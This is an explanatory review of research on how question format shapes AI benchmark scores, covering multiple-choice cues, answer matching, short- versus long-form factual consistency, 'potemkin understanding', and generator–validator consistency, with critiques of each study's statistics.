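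The behaviour persists in stronger models. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 newer models the answer options without the questions, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a benchmark of school science. They also read 180 reasoning texts from three of the models. For a hidden question about exothermic reactions, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose a car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because the engine was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. This strategy stopped working when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove.

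In other reasoning texts, models used a more defensible strategy and tried to infer the missing question. When they did this on ARC, their guess matched the original in 83% of successes and only 9% of failures. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success without the question is not always a flaw, since it can draw on the knowledge the test targets. That seems right for a test of science knowledge, but such success doesn't show whether the model could have produced the answer, because the model infers the question from a list that includes the answer. The researchers also acknowledge that the reasoning texts are only indirect evidence of how a model reached its choice.

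Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much the answer options reveal by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct one without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On MMLU-Pro, which extends MMLU from four options to ten, it reached 41%, where chance is 10%. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 19% on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro. A language model wrote the additional wrong answers, which seem to have made the correct answer easier to spot.

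A trained detector shows that the cues exist, but not that an ordinary model relies on them when it can read the question. Without that training, the same Qwen model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the answer options.

### Failing despite the knowledge

Selection tasks can also underestimate a model when a question has several defensible answers but only one is marked correct. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) gives the example of Ash, who failed a test, retook it and passed. The model has to choose whether Ash feels relieved, accomplished or proud. The answer key lists "accomplished", but the people who rated the options found "proud" most plausible, so a model that picks "proud" loses the point without having misunderstood the question.

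Other questions have no correct option, or more than one. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms*, mixed such questions with ordinary ones. The options did not include "none of these" or "both A and B", so the model had to point out the problem itself. Even with instructions that covered all three possibilities, GPT-4o got 89% of the ordinary questions right, 29% of those with no correct option and none of those with two. The three kinds came from different datasets, so some of the gap may reflect harder material, but a score of zero is hard to explain by difficulty alone. Researchers have also tested models on proverbs with no correct ending among the options.

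The option "none of the above" is meant to solve this problem, but it creates another, because choosing it requires a model to be confident enough in its own answer to reject every answer on the list.

### One problem as three question types

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, put the same 600 problems to five models as short-answer, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Half were school mathematics problems from a benchmark called GSM8K. The other half, from bAbI, required deductions from a few stated facts. The multiple-choice questions ended with the option "something else". In one version it was never correct, and in another it was always correct because the right answer was missing from the list. These are the percentages of correct final answers on the mathematics problems:

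| Model | Short answer | Five options, "something else" never correct | Five options, "something else" always correct | Statement true | Statement false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 91 | 98 | 93 | 97 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80 | 84 | 17 | 76 | 97 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75 | 77 | 19 | 74 | 86 |
| Gemma 7B | 59 | 67 | 2 | 98 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48 | 11 | 5 | 48 | 37 |

The researchers also marked the written reasoning by hand, counting it as correct only if every step was. This separates failures to solve the problem from failures to report the solution. When "something else" was always correct, GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80% of the problems, the same as for short answers, but chose the right option on only 17%. When their result was not listed, models often recalculated to try to match an option or chose the listed number closest to it. Changing the wording to "none of the above" raised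 GPT-3.5's score to 32%, although the arithmetic was the same.

Llama 3.2 1B is a starker case. When the correct number was on the list, the model's reasoning was right 46% of the time, but it chose correctly only 11% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing among the numbers. A selection score that low is very weak evidence of what the model can calculate.

Some right choices also followed wrong reasoning. On the bAbI problems where "something else" was always the correct option, GPT-4o chose it 84% of the time but reasoned correctly on only 42% of them. A model that derives a wrong answer that isn't on the list can choose "something else" and be marked correct.

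Gemma was right about 98% of true statements and 10% of false ones, so it answered "true" almost every time. Its average is 54%, barely better than guessing. Other models may have been able to reject false statements without working out the exact answer, because Song and colleagues made those statements from random numbers with as many digits as the correct answer. A rough estimate would often rule such a number out.

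In eight of 15 comparisons on the mathematics problems, models did significantly better with short answers than with multiple choice, and in two they did worse. These results do not establish that producing an answer is easier than choosing one, because five of those comparisons used the version in which "something else" was always correct. The models are also old and mostly small, and GPT-4o's accuracy hardly varied between formats on the mathematics problems. It varied more on bAbI, where GPT-4o correctly answered 82% of short-answer questions and correctly judged 68% of true statements and 97% of false ones.

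### Repairing the options or removing them

Balepur and colleagues argue that multiple-choice questions test validation, the ability to recognize a good answer, and that this is a separate skill from generation. They estimate that at most 7.2% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT queries call for validation, whereas 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's published evaluation of GPT-4 were multiple choice. They would keep the format for tests of comprehension or objective facts, with safeguards borrowed from education. One is to pair questions that have identical options but different correct answers, so that a model that ignores the question cannot get both right.

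Another safeguard is to subtract marks for wrong answers and let the model abstain. With four options and a penalty of one third of a mark, blind guessing earns nothing on average, since ¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0. A model that has eliminated two options still gains an average of a third of a mark per guess, so the penalty discourages blind guessing more than guessing from partial knowledge.

Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, instead require the model to survive changes to the options. They make 26 versions of each five-option question by shuffling the options, removing some and replacing wrong ones with "none of the above". On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, GPT-4o got 85% of the original questions right and 73% right in every version. MedLlama3, a small medical model, fell from 74% to 18%.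 Their final score scales the original accuracy down according to this drop:

adjusted score = accuracy × (1 − (accuracy − accuracy in every version))

For MedLlama3 that is 0.74 × 0.44, or about a third.

Getting every version right is a strict requirement. A model with an independent 95% chance of success on each version would pass all 26 only about 26% of the time, so the result depends on how many versions the tester makes. Every version also includes the correct answer, so "none of the above" is always wrong. A model that recognizes the correct answer by its style can therefore pass all 26, as can a model that never chooses "none of the above".

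Removing the options avoids these problems, but free text is hard to mark. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the model sees only the question and writes an answer, and a second model decides whether that answer means the same as a stored reference answer. This is easier than judging whether an answer is correct without a reference, as model judges usually must. On hard mathematics problems, where a program could check the marking, they measured agreement with the program using Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. Even a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97.

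Multiple choice scored only 0.26 on the same measure, which means that Qwen2.5-7B's success in choosing an answer was a poor guide to its success in producing one on the same problems. In about 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right answer but failed to produce it, and the rest were the reverse. The model produced the right answer to about 52% of the problems. If it had also known the answers to exactly those problems in multiple choice and guessed among four options on the others, π would have been about 0.75, so guessing alone can't explain a figure as low as 0.26.

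The researchers also tried showing the model each option separately and asking whether it was correct. Accuracy was about 50%, almost the same as for free answers, but π was still only 0.43, so comparing accuracy alone would have made the two formats look interchangeable when they were not.

On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science, accuracy fell by more than 20% across models when they had to answer without listed options. Model rankings changed on both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. These results cover only questions that have a single correct answer and make sense without their options, which excludes questions such as "Which of these best describes irony?" Filtering removed more than half of the questions and left a higher proportion of science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague or multiple answers. Safety scores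 also depend on whether questions list options or are open-ended.

### When each format has its own questions

*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on Scrum, a framework of rules for organizing software development teams. Averaged over models and prompts, accuracy was about 94% on questions with one correct option, and about 88% on both questions with several correct options and true-or-false questions. Each format had its own 32 questions, so these figures can't establish the researchers' conclusion that format influences performance, though it may well do so.

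With only 32 questions, each one is worth about three percentage points, so a model that gets 28 right scores 87.5% and one that gets 30 right scores 93.75%. A standard 95% interval for 28 out of 32 runs from about 72% to 95%. Asking three models the same questions under three prompts makes the averages look more precise, but it doesn't add any questions.

The chance levels differ too. With four options, guessing succeeds one time in four on a single-answer question and one time in six when the model must find the right pair, compared with one time in two on a true-or-false question. Corrected for guessing, the scores are roughly 93%, 86% and 75%, so multi-select and true-or-false, which had looked equal, are 11 points apart. However, the marking lowered multi-select scores, because an answer with one right option and one wrong one earned nothing.

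Several of the questions the researchers quote are difficult for reasons that have little to do with format. One true-or-false item is the statement that the Product Backlog, the list of work to be done, "might commit to a Product Goal". All three models answered true, but the correct answer in the key is false because the commitment is mandatory in Scrum. Another question is about where a team records its most useful improvements. All the models chose the backlog for the next work period, which the official guide allows, but the answer in the key is the Product Backlog. That was a single-answer question, so even the highest-scoring format contained a doubtful item.

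A fair comparison would present each fact in all three formats, as Song and colleagues did with their problems. The Scrum results are better evidence about the models' knowledge of Scrum than about the effect of format. All three models scored above the 85% pass mark on the full set of 993 questions.

### One fact alone or five together

Production tasks vary in the length of the answer, among other things. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested whether models that can state a fact in one sentence can also state it in a longer text. Their benchmark, SLAQ, has 3,000 facts from 600 Wikipedia articles, half of them among the most viewed and half among the least. For each article, a model answers five short questions separately, then one long request for the same five facts. A model judge compares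 every answer with the reference, and its verdicts matched a human marker's on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones.

The 16 models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, and most got 30–50% of the facts right. Nearly all did better on the short questions. For 73–78% of the facts, the two answers were either both right or both wrong. Much of this agreement is coincidence. If the two tasks were unrelated, a model with accuracies of 40% and 35% would still get both right or both wrong for 53% of the facts. Agreement of 75% then gives a kappa of about 0.47.

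ul Islam and colleagues also report a signed score, which is the share of facts right both times minus the share wrong both times. It was negative for every model, and they treat this as their most critical finding. But the signed score always equals the two accuracies added together minus one, however the successes overlap. It is negative whenever the accuracies add up to less than 100%. It shows that the facts were hard for these models and adds nothing about consistency.

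Within the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth. The researchers suggest that the load on the model grows as it keeps track of several requests. Alternatively, people who write five questions about an article may start with the best-known facts. Shuffling the order of the facts, or also asking for each fact in its own short question and comparing the results, would separate the two explanations.

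They also found what they call momentum. After four right answers in a row, the next was right 57% of the time, and after three wrong answers in a row, 24% of the time. One explanation is that an error leads to more errors, since each new word depends on the text so far. But the same pattern would appear if models knew some topics better than others. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each fact about half of the topics and a 20% chance on each fact about the other half, and one answer has no influence on the next. Four right answers in a row make it very likely that the topic is one the model knows better, so the chance of a fifth is about 60%. After three wrong answers, the chance of a right one is about 24%. Since the benchmark deliberately mixes popular and obscure articles, differences in topic knowledge should be ruled out first as the explanation. A tester could do this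 by inserting a wrong answer into the model's text and checking whether the next fact is less likely to be right.

In a final experiment, the researchers switched off one component at a time in four small Qwen models to find the smallest set that each model needed to produce each answer. For facts that a model got right in both formats, the sets for the short and long answers overlapped slightly more than for facts it got right in only one (0.316 against 0.272, where 1 would mean identical sets). Similarity measures of this kind predicted which group a fact belonged to with up to 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This fits the idea that a model retrieves a fact differently in a long answer and sometimes fails as a result. It doesn't show that the different retrieval causes the failure, because a wrong answer consists of different words from a right one and may need different components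 for that reason alone.

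## Explaining a concept and applying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that language models can define a concept correctly and then misapply it in ways that people do not. They conclude that it is unsafe to assume that a model that correctly defines "haiku" can also recognize one, as a teacher would usually assume of a student. They have good evidence that the models they tested had this gap, but much weaker evidence that people do not.

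### Why an exam can work for people and fail for models

For Mancoridis and colleagues, a concept is a set of rules for sorting things. "Haiku" is a concept because its rules sort poems, whereas the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth is only a fact. Let X be the set of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

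f : X → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to every string it treats as valid and 0 to every other string. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains all the interpretations that people can have, so every member of F_h except f\* is a human misunderstanding.

Nobody can check a student's answer for every string in X. Fortunately, people misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. A student who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. An examiner therefore needs only enough questions to rule out the misunderstandings that people actually have. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone set. Formally, it is a minimal set S for which:

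if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Here is an invented example with two human misunderstandings:

| Interpretation of "haiku" | The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A poem with 5, 7 and 5 syllables | A poem with 5, 8 and 5 syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| A person who expects 5, 8 and 5 | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
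| A person who accepts any three lines | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
| A possible model | Valid | Valid | Valid |

If people had only these two misunderstandings, the definition would be a keystone set by itself, because everyone who accepted it would have the correct interpretation. The model also accepts the definition, but it calls a poem with the wrong number of syllables a haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. A model has it if its interpretation matches f\* on the whole keystone set but differs elsewhere. Each string on which it differs is a potemkin.

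They conclude that keystones are a valid test of models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models can have, is the same as F_h. This condition is stricter than necessary, since it would be enough for F_l to contain no wrong interpretation that passes the keystone. But nobody has a list of the ways models go wrong that is comparable to teachers' long experience of how students do.

Exam scores are still meaningful. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample of the same kind. But it may not succeed at other tasks that use the same concepts.

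In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", and chose "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they do not.

### Thirty-two concepts and four tasks

To find out how common such failures are, Mancoridis and colleagues built a benchmark of 12 literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic decisions) and 11 psychological biases. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined each concept. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2% of them, or 211. The models also had to use the concepts in three ways:

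- Classifying meant deciding whether an example was a true instance of the concept. For literary techniques and game theory, half of the examples were. For the biases, the models read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on the correct label.
- Generating meant producing an example under extra constraints. A model might have to write an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity".
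- Editing meant changing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The potemkin rate, the failure rate after a correct definition, averaged 0.55 across the models for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. Only the classifying figure is doubled to correct for guessing, so the models gave the wrong yes-or-no answer about 27.5% of the time. A trade-press report, PPC Land's *AI models fake understanding while failing basic tasks*, treated the 55% as the raw error rate and said that models had misapplied the concepts more than half the time. In the conference proceedings, Mancoridis and colleagues give 0.44 as the overall rate for classifying, although the rates they list for the seven models still average 0.55.

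The averages also conceal large differences between subjects. These are plain error rates, undoubled and averaged over the seven models:

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Generating examples was the hardest task in game theory and the easiest for the biases, probably in part because the game theory prompts required much more than understanding the concept. A model might have to construct a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing). Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all the game theory generation tasks for the concepts they had defined correctly. A student who can define Pareto optimality might also fail some of these tasks, at least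 without pen and paper.

The answer key for the biases is open to dispute, because whether a Reddit post shows "catastrophizing" is partly a matter of opinion. Some of the 35% may therefore be reasonable disagreement with a two-to-one vote. The 21% error rate for classifying in game theory is harder to dismiss, because economics PhD students wrote the examples and the definitions are mathematical. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, got only 9% of those wrong, compared with 18–27% for the other six models. Its advantage did not extend to editing, where it tied for the worst overall rate.

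The benchmark includes too few failed definitions to show whether defining a concept correctly predicts using it correctly. Testing this requires comparing the concepts a model defined correctly with those it didn't, and the seven models failed only 13 definitions in total. Even if the models classified examples no better than chance in those 13 cases, their overall error rate would be about 28.8%, barely above the 27.5% after a correct definition. The potemkin rate is therefore close to a plain error rate on the application tasks.

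### Longer keystones and an automated test

One correct definition may be too easy a keystone. Most teachers would want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before concluding that the student understood it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated longer keystones, which required a correct definition and k correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten further classification questions correctly. In the proceedings version of the paper, this happened 19% of the time with the definition alone and 40% when k was 4. The simulation covered only the models that did better than chance.

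They describe the improvement as modest, but it is informative. If a model had the same 72.5% chance of success on every question, it would answer ten in a row correctly only 4% of the time, and four earlier successes would not change that chance. The actual figures suggest that models apply some concepts reliably and others badly, and that a few application questions help to tell them apart. This gives testers a practical reason to ask for examples as well as a definition. Even so, the longer keystone failed more often than not.

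A second procedure needs no human markers and covers nine models. It starts with a question from MMLU that the model has answered correctly. The model writes five related questions and answers them, then writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. In separate requests, the same model grades the answers. Every grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin.

The rate was 0.62, ranging from 0.36 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.86 for Gemini 2.0. These figures are also doubled, so on average about 31% of the grades were unexpected. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound. They argue that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, and either error shows misunderstanding. If the model accepts its own wrong answer, the procedure misses the mistake.

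Their example is a question about two people, one of whose father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. The model answered that they would be third cousins, then graded that answer as wrong. The answer was correct because the two share great-great-grandparents.

The argument works only if every mismatch comes from misunderstanding the concept, but a slip in arithmetic, an ambiguous question or a planted "error" that happens to be true would also produce a mismatch. The grading prompt also required the model to accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, was correct, which could lead it to reject good answers over details. Because of the doubling, 0.62 is not a lower bound on the share of questions that a model misunderstands.

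### Which objections survive

The researchers double the error rate only to correct for guessing on a yes-or-no task, as they explain in the paper. The correction assumes equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels, which they arranged for the poems and games but left to the psychologists' votes for the Reddit posts. Doubling can look like a way to inflate the error rate, but this objection is mainly about how people read the number. Printing the plain error rate next to it would have answered most of the objection.

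A more damaging objection is that people can also define things they cannot apply. Students memorize definitions for exams, and many could recite the rule for iambic pentameter without being able to write a line of it. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people, and the framework offers no way to prove that any given set of questions is a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues say they have faith that somebody who can clearly define a haiku has understood it. They answer the worry that the tasks are too hard with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Some of these are persuasive, since hardly anybody who can explain rhyme would rhyme "out" with "soft". But they picked the examples to make this point. They did not give the benchmark to people, so the claim that the pattern of failures is unlike anything in humans is unproven.

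The definition of potemkin understanding also treats every error as misunderstanding, which removes the distinction between competence and performance. A model that is right about 999 strings and wrong about one has an interpretation that differs from f\*, so it counts as having potemkin understanding. A person who once miscounted the syllables in a poem would fail the same standard, and the framework avoids this result only by leaving slips out of F_h. The definition also assumes that a model has a single function f, which is not true of a model that answers differently when asked twice.

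These seven models could define nearly every concept in the benchmark but often failed to apply it, so a correct definition from one of them was not enough evidence that it could apply the concept. This is true whether or not people have a similar gap.

### Classifying by a rule the model cannot state

People often follow rules they can't explain. Most English speakers notice that "red big ball" sounds wrong, but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) looked for this pattern in GPT-3 and GPT-4. They did most of the work by June 2023, so it is out of date as evidence about current models.

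In one study, researchers showed a model strings of five words, each labelled true or false according to a simple rule, such as whether the string contained "lizard". The model then had to label a new string, choose the rule from two statements, or state the rule in its own words. To check that the model was not following a similar rule instead, the researchers also altered the strings in ways not seen in the examples, such as misspelling the key word.

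On the three rules that each model applied best, GPT-3 labelled about 90% of the altered strings correctly but stated the rule correctly only 7% of the time. GPT-4 labelled at least 90% correctly and stated the rule correctly 72% of the time. When choosing the correct statement of the rule, GPT-3 did no better than chance, while GPT-4 was right every time. For more than a quarter of the problems, then, GPT-4 could apply and recognize the rule but not state it.

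Next, Sherburn and colleagues trained GPT-3 on several hundred labelled problems until it scored above 90% on ten rules, with both ordinary and altered strings. In 200 attempts, it never stated the rule correctly. The training may partly explain this, since it rewarded the model only for writing "True" or "False". But even after further training on correct explanations, the model never stated seven of the ten rules correctly.

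A model can label every example correctly without using the intended rule. For example, it might use "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", which gives the same labels as "contains 'lizard'" unless a test includes the made-up word. Sherburn and colleagues therefore accepted any stated rule that matched the model's behaviour over a wide range of strings, but GPT-3 still failed to state one.

A moderation model could likewise apply a policy on threats well and explain it badly.

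### Judging whether a definition is correct

The two tasks overlap when the thing to classify is a definition. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each, either by deleting a phrase or by replacing key words with related ones. For example, the standard describes a hyperparameter as a variable that defines the structure of a neural network and how it is trained, and the false version leaves out "of a neural network".

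They expected models to recognize the correct definitions, which were probably in the training data, and to miss the subtle errors. Most models did the opposite:

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 75% | 63% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 94% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33% | 96% | 65% |
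| GPT-5 Nano | 33% | 90% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 92% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16% | 96% | 56% |

A model that rejected every definition would get all the false ones right but average only 50%, so GPT-5.2's 96% on false definitions is much less impressive than it seems. If the models in the automated potemkin test had a similar tendency to reject, it would have raised their potemkin rates.

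A possible flaw in the study could explain many of the rejections. The prompt, as printed, has a place for the definition but none for the term. If the prompt given to the models also omitted the term, they had to judge whether "a variable used to define the structure…" was correct without the term it was supposed to define, and rejecting it would be understandable. Ejaz and colleagues also used only one wording of the prompt, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

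The models' written reasoning is more revealing than their scores. The standard defines standby redundancy as keeping spare elements inactive until a primary element fails. The false version omitted the primary element. GPT-5.2 restated the definition with the primary element included, then accepted the incomplete version. Claude Opus 4.6 did much the same with demand paging, which moves data into a computer's main memory only when a program needs it. The false version left out main memory as the destination, and Opus supplied it in its reasoning but still accepted the definition. In a hand-checked sample of 50 false definitions that Opus had accepted, its reasoning addressed the flaw sensibly in 62%.

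In these cases the model wrote down the relevant knowledge but did not use it to choose the label. Whether that was a mistake is sometimes debatable. A person who reads that an element stays inactive "until a failure occurs" would probably also infer which failure was meant, and might accept the definition as correct in a conversation but not in a standard. Opus and the researchers may have disagreed about how complete a definition has to be.

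### Naming a rule and following it

Unlike a definition in a standard, a rule for playing rock-paper-scissors leaves no room for such disagreements. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated players who either chose moves at random in fixed proportions or followed a rule, such as a set response to each possible last move by the opponent. A model read the record of a game, identified the players' strategies and continued the game. In a further test, it saw the true history at every step and predicted only the next move, so an early mistake could not affect later predictions.

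When they had identified the player correctly, the models chose the move that the rule required this often:

| Model | Correct next move |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning mode | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chat mode | 66.7% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time, so the two weaker results show a real failure to follow a rule that the model had just identified, even though applying the rule takes only one step. Both DeepSeek rows come from the same underlying model, so the result also depends heavily on whether the model reasons first. The models followed rules better after identifying the player correctly, but some also followed the right rule after naming the wrong player, partly because several players had similar rules.

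Of 282 strategies that models identified wrongly, 42% still had almost the same proportions of rock, paper and scissors as the true strategy, so comparing only move counts would have missed many of these failures.

Wang and colleagues also tested random sequences in which the next action depended on up to eight earlier ones. The models' continuations became less faithful as that number grew, even when the prompt stated the rules. A simple program that counted which actions had followed each series of recent actions stayed more faithful. But because the sequences were random, a model had to produce actions in the right proportions as well as apply the rule, which might be hard even for a person who understood the rule perfectly.

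*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) looked for a similar gap in a market game in which two firms choose locations and prices. The models answered written questions about the game rather than playing it. On three of the eight questions, they had to use market data to infer something hidden. For these three, a model judge recorded separately whether each response identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle. GPT-4.1-mini identified the principle in 8 of 27 responses and applied it in none. GPT-5-mini identified it in 10 and applied it in 5.

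Singh reports closing the gap for GPT-5-mini with a prompt that asked it to state its principles, then make predictions and then decide. Identification and execution both came to 7 out of 27, but the paper's own table still lists a gap of 14.8%, or 4 responses. Most likely, 4 responses identified the principle without carrying it out and another 4 did the reverse. The totals also converged partly because the model identified the principle less often than before. The study used only three questions and two small models from one company, so its results are at most suggestive. A wrong final number could also reflect an error in calculation rather than strategy.

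### Supplying the definition

If a model misapplies a concept because it remembers the definition imperfectly, putting the definition in the prompt should help. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, tried this with four older models on four classification tasks. In one, which used pairs of everyday sentences, the model had to decide whether the first sentence made the second certainly true, certainly false or neither. The others were about mental health, hate speech and fact-checking. The table shows scores without and then with expert-written definitions of the labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

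| Model | Sentence pairs | Mental health | Hate speech | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.86 → 0.80 | 0.41 → 0.46 | 0.33 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.32 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.47 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.16 | 0.14 → 0.23 | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| Phi-3 | 0.48 → 0.38 | 0.33 → 0.38 | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 → 0.32 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.12 | 0.03 → 0.05 |

Definitions made every model worse on the sentence pairs and better on hate speech. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that models already understand everyday inference well, and that definitions disrupt this understanding, but that models need help with specialized labels. Datasets also define hate speech differently, so the definition may help by specifying what counts as hate speech in that dataset.

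To test whether the models were following the definitions, the researchers swapped them between labels, for example giving "neutral" the definition of "contradiction". GPT-4's score on the sentence pairs fell only from 0.83 to 0.74. If it had followed the swapped definitions perfectly, it would have scored about −0.2 on average against the original labels, so it mostly kept to the usual meanings. The swap influenced it more on hate speech, where its score fell from 0.42 to 0.27. When given flatly incorrect definitions for the sentence pairs, it declined to answer.

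Better explanations did not always come with better labels. When GPT-4 received definitions and worked examples for hate speech, the overlap between its explanations and the reference explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.31, but its classification score fell from 0.33 to 0.30. The overlap score counts shared words, so GPT-4 may have learned the style of the reference explanations from the examples but little about hate speech.

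Stronger models follow a stated definition much more reliably than weaker ones. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested models on 1,244 questions that give a familiar word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. On this simple task, the best models of late 2026 almost always apply the definition they are given.

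Contracts are harder. One distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. Without the definition, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly concluded that the distributor had to report use of a similar, unlisted name. It corrected itself when shown the definition. Across 1,500 such questions, seeing the definitions raised its accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0%, because it corrected 163 of its 320 errors but made 83 new ones. Some of the remaining errors may not be the model's fault, because definitions can refer to other parts of a contract and the answer key, which a language model wrote, may be wrong. Two other models checked 20 of the questions, and both supported the key on only 13.

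Wu and Xiao also compared definitions from the source with ones that the model wrote itself. Their 761 questions used an invented vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group, in which some ordinary words had special meanings. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 70% right without a definition and 97% with the source's. When it first explained the term from its own knowledge and then received that explanation, it got 71%. These explanations fixed 86 errors but turned 79 correct answers into wrong ones, so they affected the model's choices but didn't supply the missing information. A model that lacks a word's special meaning can explain and apply the word in its usual sense, which makes it consistent across the two tasks but wrong in both.

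## Producing an answer and judging it

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) begin *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* with this example. They call the property ChatGPT lacked generator–validator consistency, meaning that a model confirms its own answer when asked to judge it in a separate request. Judging is a classification task like those in the experiments on definitions, except that the model wrote the example it classifies.

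### Two experiments from 2023

If this consistency were measured by how often a model approves its own answers, a model that approves everything would score 100%. Li and colleagues prevent this by using two kinds of task in which guessing scores 50%. In the first, the model is asked at random for either a correct or an incorrect answer, and then has to decide whether what it wrote is correct. In the second, it sees its answer next to an alternative, in random order, and has to pick the better one.

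They ran the test in June 2023 on six tasks. "Plan arithmetic" means changing one number in an equation so that it gives a new total. In the persona task, the model has to stay in character when the request conflicts with the character's beliefs, such as an advocate of gun control writing about the benefits of the right to bear arms. The table gives the percentage of consistent pairs:

| Model | Arithmetic | Plan arithmetic | Persona | Trivia | Rewriting in a style | Harmful questions |
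|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76 | 62 | 52 | 95 | 94 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 68 | 66 | 80 | 90 | 93 | – |
| text-davinci-003 | 84 | 60 | 68 | 87 | 86 | – |
| Alpaca-30B | 54 | 50 | 49 | 80 | 75 | 52 |

The last column is blank for the OpenAI models because they gave the same stock reply to every harmful question. GPT-4 averaged 76%, or only 0.52 after correcting for chance, and it did barely better than guessing on the persona task.

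When a model's answer and its judgement of that answer are inconsistent, the inconsistency doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppose a model has to change one number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 so that the total is 52, and it gives 4 × 7 + 3 × 11, an answer that appears in Li and colleagues' paper. The total is 61, whereas changing the 4 to a 1 would have given 52. If the model then judges its answer to be false, the answer and judgement count as inconsistent even though the judgement is right.

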